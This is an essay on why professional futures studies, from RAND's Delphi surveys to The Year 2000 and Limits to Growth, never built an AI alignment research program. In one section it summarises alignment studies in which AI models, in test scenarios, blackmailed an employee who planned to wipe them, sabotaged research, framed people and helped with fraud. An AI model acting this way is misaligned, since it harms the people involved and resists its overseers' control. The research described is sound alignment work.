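# Why professional futures studies never produced a machine alignment research program

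## What futures studies is, and what an alignment research program needs

Futures studies is the organised profession that studies possible, probable and preferable futures. Its members call themselves futurists, though some prefer to call the field futures research or foresight, and they work in universities, consultancies, companies and government offices. The profession grew out of American military research and European planning in the 1960s and has its own societies, journals, degree courses and methods. A futurist may survey experts about when a technology will arrive, write contrasting scenarios for an oil company, or help a town decide what it wants to be in thirty years.

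Futurists took an early interest in machines with broadly human or greater intelligence. The historian Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, describes a 1964 forecasting survey in which experts had to consider the day when computers would be the most significant form of intelligence, alongside mining on the moon and the chemical control of ageing. But the research program on making such machines do what people intend, now called AI alignment, was built by people from outside futures studies, starting in about 2000. Why a profession devoted to the long-term future did not start this work depends a good deal on what kind of profession it was.

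The definition names three kinds of future. A possible future is anything that could happen, however unlikely. A probable future is one that people have reason to expect, usually on the assumption that present trends and policies continue. A preferable future is one that somebody wants, which raises the question of who. For a city's water supply, a ten-year drought is possible, slowly rising demand is probable, and the council would prefer cheap, clean water in every district. The futurist compares these futures so that the council can see what it would have to change.

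In *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*, Kristóf (2024) finds an early version of the scheme in the work of the American policy scientist Harold Lasswell. Lasswell examined the possible and probable futures that would follow from current policies, then argued for different policies that would lead to a desired one. In the 1960s, the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel supplied a philosophy for the scheme. He held that people cannot know the future and can only make reasoned conjectures about several futures, so he considered the work an art and not a science.

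Applied to machine intelligence, the scheme raises a forecaster's question, whether and when such machines will come, and a citizen's question, whether we want them. Neither leads to the engineer's question of how to build the machine so that it does what its builders wanted. The scheme allows this question, but a futurist could study all three kinds of future carefully without ever asking it.

### From RAND and the planning offices

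In the United States, the profession began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of military spending in the Second World War. Its staff used computer simulation, game theory and advanced mathematics to reduce uncertainty about nuclear war, and some of them came to believe that the same tools would work on society. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear conflict there. Olaf Helmer, a co-author of the 1964 survey, developed the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer the same questions over several rounds. He wrote that a general theory of prediction would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

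In France the impulse came from public administration, and American funding soon followed. Gaston Berger, who directed French higher education, wanted businessmen, intellectuals and policymakers to reflect together on the future, because he thought change had become so fast that society had to anticipate dangers before it met them. The Ford Foundation funded de Jouvenel's Futuribles project (the word fuses *futurs possibles*). Andersson shows from the foundation's archives that its officers wanted a liberal alternative to the Marxist-influenced planning then spreading in the Third World. As de Jouvenel grew more interested in the theory of conjecture, the officers complained that he had strayed, and they did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967. The Soviet Union had its own forecasting tradition, *prognostik*, which went back to the five-year plans.

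Robert Jungk, a journalist, and Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, soon objected that experts working for armies, ministries and large corporations were taking possession of the future. Andersson uses the term "futures studies" only for this dissenting strand, which treated the future as something for people to imagine and make rather than predict. The name now covers the whole profession, including forecasters, but the two sides never fully settled their disagreement.

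### The societies and the journals

Most of the institutions date from a short stretch of years around 1970.

| Institution | Date | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Futurist* | 1966–67 | Trial issue of 1 July 1966; volume 1, number 1 in 1967 |
| World Future Society | 28 October 1966 | Announced at a lunch in Washington |
| *Futures* | 1968 | Academic journal |
| Institute for the Future | 1968 | Helmer among the founders |
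| *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* | 1969 | Academic journal |
| World Futures Studies Federation | 26 May 1973 | Founded in Paris, after conferences in Oslo, Kyoto and Bucharest |
| Association of Professional Futurists | 2002 | First meeting in Seattle |

The dates for the two academic journals come from Kristóf. Andersson dates the start of *Futures* a year later, but the difference matters little here. The federation's own history gives the same date, to the day, as UIA's *World Futures Studies Federation (WFSF)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations. The early dates for the magazine come from the library record for World Future Society's *The Futurist* (1967).

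The founders' aims for these bodies are more telling than the dates. Edward Cornish started the World Future Society out of fear. In *The Search for Foresight*, Cornish (2007) recalls that during the nuclear crises of 1961 and 1962 he collected brochures from the Australian embassy and seriously considered moving his family to Australia. He was then a journalist at the National Geographic Society and wanted a magazine, and the World Future Society came about largely to sponsor it. One of his partners, Charles Williams of the National Science Foundation, argued for a scientific body with qualifications for membership. Cornish pointed out that if they required a doctorate, neither he nor Williams nor their treasurer could join. They settled on open membership, with special services for professionals.

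The society's objectives included investigating the future seriously and improving the methods for doing so, but they ruled out advocating particular ideologies or engaging in politics. A University of Michigan description similarly presents the society's magazine, *The Futurist*, as a "neutral clearinghouse" with no position on what the future will or should be like. An organisation this neutral can publish articles on both dangerous machines and undersea farming, but it is badly placed to decide that one of these subjects deserves twenty years of work.

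The World Futures Studies Federation came out of the dissenting strand and describes its founders as people who wanted to open the field to cultural pluralism. It came to a similar restraint in a different way. In *WFSF and I*, Dator (2005) recalls that the federation was planned as a network for grassroots and professional futures work, and explicitly not as a centralised "doer" of such work, so that nobody would associate it with any one future. The much younger Association of Professional Futurists says in its *FAQs* that its purpose is to promote professional excellence and demonstrate the value of futures thinking.

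The Institute for the Future, by contrast, did research for paying sponsors. Andersson calls it a "civilian RAND", and according to the institute's *Our Future History*, Helmer brought the Delphi method with him. Its early reports, which carry their sponsors' names, covered employee benefits for DuPont, the telephone industry for AT&T, and no-fault car insurance and bankruptcy reform for the National Science Foundation. The institute also lists a paper by the engineer Paul Baran on the state of computer development by the year 2000, a study of the social impact of computers, and a long series on conferencing by computer. So it had technical people, and sponsors who would pay for work on computing. But the list includes no sponsor who wanted to know how to control a machine more intelligent than its owner, which is unsurprising for 1970.

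*Asleep at the wheel* (Slaughter, 2008), written by an insider, harshly criticizes the largest of these bodies. Slaughter complained that its conferences had the same speakers and technology fads every year, and that its publications mostly digested other people's work. He had grievances, since the society had dropped his agenda item and its review journal had panned one of his books. He also belonged to a rival school, critical futures studies, whose members ask whose interests a picture of the future serves. His tone should therefore carry little weight. His complaint about digests is more believable, because a clearinghouse's job is roughly to digest other people's work.

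### What alignment research produces

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. It differs from ordinary reliability because a misaligned system may work extremely well toward a goal nobody intended. A research program needs a shared problem, agreed methods, results that build on one another, and people and money to keep it going.

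*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) is an example. It investigates why AI models sometimes did terrible things in invented test situations, and what kind of training would prevent this in situations nobody had thought to test. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had reported the behavior the year before, in models from across the industry. In one test, a model acting as an office agent learns from company email that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's own Claude, threatened to expose the affair.

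They first generated thousands of situations much like three tests of bad behaviour (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained a Claude model on them. Its average rate of bad behaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

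The more interesting experiment used training conversations that hardly resembled the tests. In them, a human user faces the ethical dilemma, and Claude gives advice in keeping with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for the model. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct, which training on near-copies of the tests had not achieved. The researchers then removed steps from their procedure to see which mattered. When they left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose back to 19%.

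The experiments covered only a few test situations and one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues state that aligning superintelligent systems remains unsolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Still, in this kind of research one group reports a failure, and another proposes a cause, tries remedies, finds that the obvious one barely works, and publishes numbers that a third group can challenge within months. Forecasts can also be right or wrong, but futurists who made a forecast for the year 2000 had to wait until then to find out.

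### The problem in print before the profession

Norbert Wiener stated the central problem before any of the futurists' institutions existed. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May, he disputed the comfortable belief that nothing comes out of a machine that its maker did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

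*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a program that played checkers. The simplest such program gives numerical weights to factors like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of its games and works out which weights would have best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat its programmer, who had supplied every factor it considered but still could not foresee its play.

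Wiener thought speed made this dangerous, because even if people can in principle understand anything a machine does, they may understand it too late. An off switch does not solve the problem, since someone has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from his legs. In another example, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt on bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped the plant six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people are going to use machines they cannot interrupt in time, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one they actually want, and not something that only resembles it.

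That sentence comes close to stating the alignment problem. Decades later, a contributor to LessWrong, a blog of the rationalist community (people devoted to better reasoning and to the risks of AI), noted the overlap in a post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. Wiener also saw why greater intelligence would make the problem worse. We want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but complete cleverness and complete obedience do not go together. He offered no method for solving the problem. He advised using the imagination to its full strength before using the machine, and he expected the human brain to keep some advantage for a long time.

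It seems unlikely that all futurists missed Wiener's warning. *Science* is a well-known journal, and both Kristóf and Andersson count cybernetics, Wiener's own subject, among the influences on futures studies. In February 1964 Wiener repeated the warning to a mass readership in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, where he again described a computer that wins a war technically and destroys everything. But he blamed the danger mainly on the "intellectual laziness" of people who would rather leave decisions to a machine. A reader could easily have taken away a lesson about human character and missed the underlying technical problem.

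The other early statement came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good argued that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an explosion of progress. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. He returned to the social consequences of artificial intelligence in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 anthology he edited.

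The version people still quote appeared in 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

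The benefits depend on the machine being docile, a condition Good states in half a sentence. Nobody would be in a position to correct a machine that wasn't. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile, and most of the paper is about how one might build the machine at all.

### Four things a program needs

A research program requires more than a published problem. In hindsight, we can identify four things that had to be in place for results like that of Kutasov and colleagues.

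An alignment research program needs a stated problem specific enough for someone to work on, such as "How do we give a machine a purpose that is really ours?" rather than "Computers will change society." That question was available from 1960, so a lack of the idea cannot by itself explain the profession's silence on alignment.

An alignment research program needs a reason to start now. People will start early only if they believe either that capable machines are coming soon or that the safety work will take very long. Someone who expected the machines in two hundred years, or who thought the work would be quick once they arrived, could agree with everything Good wrote and still go back to the population problem.

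An alignment research program needs methods that can yield technical results, such as a proof, a program, or an experiment with a clear outcome. Of the four requirements, this was the hardest to meet in the 1960s. Kutasov and colleagues had language models to train and test, while Wiener had a checkers-playing program. Some of the theory needs only pencil and paper, so the lack of capable machines is only a partial excuse. It also matters that futurists were trained in surveys, scenarios and games for planners.

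An alignment research program also needs money to pay people for several years to work on one question whose answer no client is waiting for. Futurists had funding, but the Ford Foundation dropped Futuribles when de Jouvenel followed his own interests, and the Institute for the Future worked on what its sponsors paid for.

These four affect one another, since money tends to follow urgency and good methods attract people. One could reasonably add a fifth, such as colleagues who reward results. They are useful because we can check them decade by decade against what futurists wrote and did.

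Such a check is necessary because "never produced" is a strong claim. It covers some sixty years, several languages and a profession without clear boundaries, and a single sustained line of futurist work on controlling intelligent machines would refute it. Near misses are also evidence, because they show which of the four was lacking at the time. In one very small near miss, at a World Future Society meeting in New York in the mid-1980s, Slaughter suggested to Isaac Asimov that truly intelligent robots might be entirely alien to us, unlike the ones in his fiction. Asimov paused and said that maybe he would write a story about that, but Slaughter does not think he ever did.

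## Expert panels and forecasts of thinking machines, 1959 to 1967

Forecasters in the 1950s had no theory for predicting a society's future, so they needed another reason for people to take them seriously. Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered one in their 1959 paper *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse from exact laws, but a doctor, an engineer or a diplomat uses rules that hold in most cases and fills the gaps from experience that he could not fully write down. Helmer and Rescher saw nothing unscientific in relying on such a person. They argued that where no good theory exists, the expert is an instrument of prediction, and other people can test him as they would any instrument.

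They suggested two tests. The first counts how often the outcome the expert rated most probable occurred. The second checks whether his probabilities match events, so that about 70% of the things he calls 70% likely happen. Forecasters now call this match calibration.

Both tests need a record of past predictions. In 1959 artificial intelligence had existed as a named research field for about three years. No machine of broadly human ability had arrived, so nobody had a record of predicting one correctly. Nobody could therefore show that the members of a panel on thinking machines, however brilliant, were experts in Helmer and Rescher's sense.

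Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made a more practical case for consulting experts. Governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead. Such plans rest on somebody's hunches about the distant future, so planners might as well collect those hunches carefully from people who know the field. Gordon and Helmer promised little, but they thought even a slight improvement on casual guesses was worth having when the stakes were so large. They also thought that experts who had to give reasons might produce the beginnings of a theory.

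### How a Delphi survey works

They collected the hunches using Delphi, a method Helmer and his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey had introduced in 1953. Dalkey explains in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that the organisers report the group's answers to its anonymous members between rounds and use a statistical summary of the last round, usually the median, as the result.

Helmer and Dalkey designed the Delphi method to avoid the faults of committees. A committee tends to follow whoever talks most, and Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much someone talked and how much they knew. Members also give way to the majority, and much of their discussion is irrelevant to the problem.

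The median of a group's estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. Suppose nine people estimate a date, and the true date is later than the middle estimate. The four people who guessed earlier than the middle were then all further from the truth. If the true date is earlier, the same is true of the four who guessed later. Dalkey called this a very weak statement, and it is, because if all nine people are wildly wrong, the median is too.

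He tested the rest of the procedure in 1968 on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They formed 14 groups and gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions that could be checked in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to forecasts of thinking machines. Dalkey sorted the information used in decisions into knowledge, opinion and speculation, according to how much evidence supported it. He meant Delphi for opinion, and had little advice about speculation except to avoid it where possible. The students were estimating facts that somebody already knew, whereas predicting when a machine would outthink people was much closer to speculation. Critics of Delphi raised objections of this sort in the 1970s.

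In the first round of the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer asked a panel on science to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They reduced the replies to 49 items. In the next round, each respondent distributed 100 percentage points of probability across time intervals, including options for "later" and "never". One item that went through the full procedure was the chemical control of heredity.

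Suppose a respondent gave the event a 20% chance of happening before 1986 and a 30% chance of happening from 1986 to 1997. His total reaches 50% by 1997, so 1997 is his "50% year", the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The organisers ranked all the respondents' 50% years. The median was 1993 and the quartiles were 1982 and 2033, so the middle half of the answers spanned 51 years.

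Gordon and Helmer then told the panel that its members agreed this would happen but disagreed about when. They narrowed the item to hereditary defects, asked panelists directly for the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, and asked anyone who gave an unusually early or late date to explain why. The median moved to 2000 and the quartiles to 1989 and 2015.

For the last round, the organisers told the panel why a minority had forecast a much later date, or never. The minority had argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach, so somebody would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside the womb. The organisers also narrowed the question again, to the feasibility of treating *some* defects. The median stayed at 2000, with quartiles of 1990 and 2010. The gap between the quartiles had shrunk from 51 years to 26 and then to 20.

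Some of the narrowing in the range probably came from people reasoning their way toward agreement. But the question and the group answering it had each changed twice, and Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that clearer wording had helped.

### The RAND study of 1964

Theodore Gordon was an engineer who consulted for RAND. He and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the respondents were RAND staff and seven more were RAND consultants. The 82 included 51 engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians, nine social scientists and five writers. Bertrand de Jouvenel took part, as did the philosophers Carl Hempel and Stephen Toulmin and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

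The organisers divided the participants into six panels: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Everyone also received the other panels' questionnaires, and some people answered those too.

The automation panel was small. It returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires over the four rounds, and 42% of its participants answered only once. Even so, the study had a large influence. According to *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper from an international research institute in Austria, futures research got much of its early impetus from the long-range studies at RAND and at the aerospace company TRW.

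The automation panel dated 25 developments. In order of date, it expected:

- a tenfold rise in investment in computers for process control, air traffic control that tracks every aircraft, direct links between shops and banks, simple teaching machines, and office automation that displaces a quarter of the workforce;
- education as a respectable leisure pastime, sophisticated teaching machines, libraries that find and copy material automatically, automated legal searches, and translation with correct grammar;
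- automated rapid transit, automatic decisions by management in industrial and national planning, electronic artificial limbs and radar for the blind, automated interpretation of medical symptoms, and computers that come off a production line and then learn through "education";
- robots as refuse collectors, sewer inspectors and "household slaves", computers with access to all business records for tax collection, a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, a universal language that grows out of automated communication, and automated voting on legislation;
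- automated highways, newspapers printed at home, a direct link between brain and computer, a guaranteed economic minimum for the world's population, and centralised wiretapping.

For some of these, Gordon and Helmer give exact figures.

| Development | Median year | Range of the middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Automatic decisions at management level | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
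| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| Guaranteed economic minimum for the world | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

The panel expected a machine to match a very gifted person's test scores in about 26 years, sooner than it expected newspapers to be printed at home. Gordon and Helmer used "man-machine symbiosis" to mean extending a person's intelligence by connecting his brain electrically to a computer. The science panel predicted this for 2020, though at least a quarter of its answers were "never".

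Before asking about the IQ machine, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel about "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which they listed under social developments, near anti-automation laws and wiretapping. The answers varied widely, and at least a quarter were "never". Gordon and Helmer decided that the wording was too vague. In the next round they asked instead about a machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. Finally they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions. The median then moved to 1990, and the range between the quartiles shrank to 16 years.

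Gordon and Helmer present the replacement of a vague question with a precise one as a success for careful wording. For a forecaster it was, since nobody can say in what year a machine becomes "most significant". But the precise question was about a test score, and it left out the original subject, which was the position of people in a world where something else was more intelligent. A respondent could put a date on the test score without considering what the machine would be for or whether anyone could stop it. Gordon and Helmer could have split the old question into several precise ones on the same subject, but they had no particular reason to, since they wanted dates that experts could agree on.

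The science panel had a nearly identical item about computers becoming the most significant source of intelligence. Its members agreed that this was decades away, if it ever happened, and the organisers announced the consensus and moved on to other items.

Some of the panellists had evidently thought about more than test scores. One idea that surprised Gordon and Helmer was using computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. This comes close to Norbert Wiener's warning about clever slaves, but the idea came up in a question about how scientists would organise their work, where it was only a desirable trend to rate.

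The IQ machine may also have been easy to overlook because the same study gave dates for developments as strange as the control of gravity and the breeding of apes to do menial labour. When Bauman (2020) looked back at the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, she mentioned the apes and gravity control but not the IQ machine.

### Unemployment and war

Besides the 25 dates, the organisers asked the automation panel about unemployment. Almost everyone thought it was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while most thought suitable measures would prevent the worst.

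The panel proposed ten measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of adoption. It rated creating new types of jobs highest, followed by retraining people who had lost theirs. It also considered a large vocational training program, education for leisure, aid to underdeveloped regions, two years of compulsory schooling after high school, a working week one-fifth shorter, public works on the scale of the New Deal, and a retirement age five years lower. It rated laws to protect household and service jobs from automation lowest, judging them ineffective and undesirable.

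The panel's ten responses all concern how people will support themselves and spend their time when machines do the work. None concerns a machine that does something its owners did not want. This is partly because the organisers had asked specifically how to enjoy the benefits of automation while limiting unemployment.

The war panel worked under the same rules, but its members estimated the probability of another major war, first in June 1963 and again in January 1964. In January the median was 10% for the next ten years and 25% for the next 25 (Gordon and Helmer elsewhere give the longer-range figure as 20%). Nobody who answered both times raised his ten-year estimate. The members also divided the risk by cause: 45% for the escalation of a political crisis, 37% for the escalation of a minor war under way, 11% for inadvertence and 7% for a surprise attack.

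Then they proposed 42 ways of making war less likely and assessed each for desirability, effectiveness and likelihood of adoption. They favoured more secure command and control, and weapons that could survive an attack but were useless for launching one by surprise. They also considered a standing United Nations police force and war games in which American and Soviet planners might swap sides. They were much less keen on an organised refusal by scientists to work on weapons.

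Finally, each member estimated how much his favoured measures would reduce the danger of war. The median probability of war fell by about 70% or more over both periods, but the typical member's estimate fell by only 25% for ten years and 33% for 25 years.

The panel had gone a long way toward a research agenda. It had named a catastrophe, estimated its probability, broken down its causes, listed remedies, and roughly estimated how much they would help. The organisers could have given the automation panel the same forms with the headings changed. Its members would then have estimated how likely people were to lose control of a thinking machine within 25 years of building it, and whether this would happen by accident, through a badly chosen goal, or because the machine was too fast for them. They would also have listed what the builders could do beforehand and estimated how much it would help.

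The answers might have been poor. Gordon and Helmer noticed that even the war panel had no significantly new ideas, although RAND had studied war for years. But a poor list of 42 proposals still gives the next person something to improve. Helmer was stressing this use of forecasts by 1967, when he wrote in *Prospects of Technological Progress* that he had little to add to the forecasts themselves and preferred to discuss how technological forecasting helps to shape the future of society.

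The format could therefore handle a catastrophe, but only if somebody named it first. The organisers named war before they sent out any questionnaires. Everyone on the panel had lived through a world war, and the Cuban missile crisis was less than a year old when the study began. The procedure had no way to uncover a danger that neither the organisers nor the panel already had in mind. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover the unexpected and had to concentrate on events that people could extrapolate from the present.

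Gordon and Helmer end their study with four warnings, about war, the distribution of resources, the reorganisation of society around automation, and eugenics. They admit that eugenics was "not upon us as yet", but think it might become possible within a generation or two and that the dangers of mismanaging it are too obvious to spell out. The science panel's median date for modifying genes was 2000, ten years after the date forecast for a machine with an IQ above 150. Yet the study gives no separate warning about such machines, which appear only as "high-IQ machines" in a sketch of the year 2000. This counts against the explanation that a machine 26 years away was too distant to worry about.

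The difference was that every reader knew the terrible history of eugenics, while dangerous machines were known mostly from fiction, apart from warnings by I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Isaac Asimov, one of the 82 respondents, had been writing since the 1940s about robots whose built-in rules produce behaviour that nobody expected, so at least one respondent had thought about the problem for twenty years. The published list of respondents doesn't show which panel each was on, so it is unclear whether he answered the questions on automation.

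### The Triple Revolution

The public shared the automation panel's worry. In March 1964, six months before the RAND study came out, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and Robert Theobald, an economist who later became well known as a futurist. The memorandum described three simultaneous revolutions, in weapons, in human rights and in what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

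The committee gave most of its attention to cybernation, which it argued would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Most people claimed their share of what the economy produced through a wage, so they would lose that claim if the economy no longer needed their work. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income as a right. It also called for spending on education, housing, public transport and other public works to ease the transition.

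The RAND panel and the committee had similar expectations of machines but proposed different remedies. The panel's ten measures would mostly keep people in jobs, prepare them for new ones or divide the work among more people. The panel also forecast international agreements on a guaranteed minimum, with a median date of 2024, while the committee wanted a national guarantee immediately.

Economics did not fully support either group. One RAND respondent commented that technology and the level of employment were unrelated, and that technical change was no faster than it had been for a hundred years. A national commission on automation, which Congress set up in 1964, reported in 1966 that the general level of unemployment depended mainly on the demand for goods and much less on technology.

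Within about two years, the threat computers posed to jobs had led to a memorandum to the president, a set of expert ratings and a federal commission. The memorandum discussed weapons and computers together, as Norbert Wiener had. But Wiener had combined them in a single example, his war-gaming machine, while the memorandum treated weapons as a danger to survival and computers as a danger to wages.

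The fear that computers would outwit people was just as public as the fear that they would take jobs. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) appeared in *Fortune* in October 1964, the month after the RAND study, with a photograph of Arthur Samuel at a checkerboard. Samuel had written the learning program that Norbert Wiener used as his example. Any forecaster who read the business press could have come across the question there. But no group had an obvious reason to take it up, because no one was yet losing anything to a machine that outwitted its owner, whereas unions, mayors and employers all had reasons to want a policy on lost jobs.

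As the decade went on, futurists' worries about automation became milder. Time's essay *The Futurists* reported their expectation that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy. By one estimate, a family with nobody at work would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. The difficulty would be how to use leisure, and Herman Kahn foresaw a pleasure-oriented society full of "wholesome degeneracy".

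### *The Year 2000*

Kahn had left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre. There he and Anthony J. Wiener (not Norbert) wrote *The Year 2000* (1967), probably the best-known futurist book of the decade. Their essay *The Next Thirty-Three Years* appeared in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which published the discussions of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences commission led by the sociologist Daniel Bell.

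Kahn and Wiener did not poll experts. They built what they called a "surprise-free" projection, a picture of the future that would surprise them less than any other specific picture they could draw. It begins with current trends and corrects them for what informed people already expect. A simple extrapolation of world population carries the present growth rate forward, whereas a surprise-free projection bends the curve down if demographers already expect birth rates to fall. (The RAND population panel had bent it down in just this way.)

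They did not expect the whole picture to come true, since a third of a century was very unlikely to pass without surprises. They used it as a baseline, which they called the standard world, and worked out variations in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered.

This is a sensible way to organise a book with such a broad scope, but the baseline depends heavily on whose expectations count. If most informed people do not expect something, it is left out, however strong the arguments of the few who do. Good had published his argument for an intelligence explosion only two years before, and such an event is very far from surprise-free.

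Kahn and Wiener list one hundred technical innovations that they consider very likely by 2000. Open Philanthropy recounts that a panel of experts later scored the list. It includes pocket telephones, home computers, programmed dreams, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and the extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans. Engineers call a device "slaved" when it follows the movements or signals of another, so a slaved robot is under control by definition.

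A separate, shorter list contains less likely but important possibilities, starting with "true" artificial intelligence, followed by practical fusion power. Together, the two lists seem fairly reassuring, because the machine that might not be obedient was considered less likely than the obedient ones, which were very likely.

The book's chapter on science and technology is much bolder. Kahn and Wiener point out that computer capacity had grown about tenfold every two or three years. Even if growth slowed considerably, they write, capacity could improve by a factor of between a hundred thousand and ten billion by the end of the century. They conclude that by 2000 computers are "likely to match, simulate, or surpass" some of people's most "human-like" intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. They admit that this is not certain, but write that if computers could not equal certain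 human abilities, that would be among the most important discoveries of the century.

This can be reconciled with the list, since a computer might surpass people at several things without having "true" intelligence, a term the list leaves undefined. But the passage puts the burden of proof on those who believe in a permanent human advantage, which is a remarkable position for 1967. So it would be wrong to say that leading futurists dismissed the idea of machines overtaking people.

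In the same passage, Kahn and Wiener reject the saying that a computer can create nothing its designer did not put in. They wanted to show that computers might become far more capable than readers supposed. Norbert Wiener had attacked the same belief in his Chicago lecture, but as part of a warning about control. That warning had been in print for seven years, but Kahn and Wiener's argument did not include it.

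Kahn was unusually well placed to supply it. He had made his name by thinking carefully about catastrophes that others avoided, and *The Year 2000* discusses at length how a nuclear war might start. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he had even analysed an imaginary Doomsday Machine that nobody could stop once it was triggered. It consisted of a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life, and a computer that would set it off automatically if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. The machine was a frightening, cheap and credible deterrent, but Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and leave no one a chance to intervene.

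Kahn, a founder of the profession, clearly described loss of control in his account of the Doomsday Machine, which appeared in the same year as Norbert Wiener's article in *Science*. But the Doomsday Machine only carries out one fixed instruction, and Kahn's remedy was not to build it. A computer that could match people's creative abilities would be useful for almost everything, so its owners would have strong reasons to build it, and they could not list in advance everything it might do. Kahn's remedy would then not be enough, and somebody would have to work out how to control the machine while it was running.

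## The 1970s: world problems for futurists, postponed risks for AI researchers

In the 1970s a large group of forecasters spent years on technical work about a catastrophe that had not happened yet, the exhaustion of the planet. In March 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, written for the Club of Rome, an international circle of industrialists, scientists and officials. They had built a computer model, World3, that tracked global population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

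World3 consists of feedback loops. A larger population has more children, so it grows faster. Factories make the equipment for more factories, but they also use up ores and fuels. As these become scarce, more equipment has to go into extracting them, leaving less to replace what wears out. When the group ran the model assuming no major policy changes, population and industry grew until resources ran short, then fell steeply before 2100. When they doubled the assumed resources, pollution caused the fall instead.

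Futurists could dispute a result like this in detail. In 1973 *Futures* printed a long critique by researchers at the University of Sussex, who attacked the model's data and its pessimism about technology. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel followed in 1974 with a second Club of Rome model, which divided the world into regions. A group in Bariloche, Argentina, built a model to find out whether the world could meet everyone's basic needs. Within a few years the subject had a shared problem, a common method, sponsors, and results that rival groups could challenge. Many of the modellers were engineers and economists who never called themselves futurists, but they argued partly in futurists' journals. So the profession seems to have had room for a research program on a distant danger.

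The method could in principle have covered thinking machines, because I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which better machines design still better ones. But modellers would have had no figures for that loop, whereas they could get population figures from governments.

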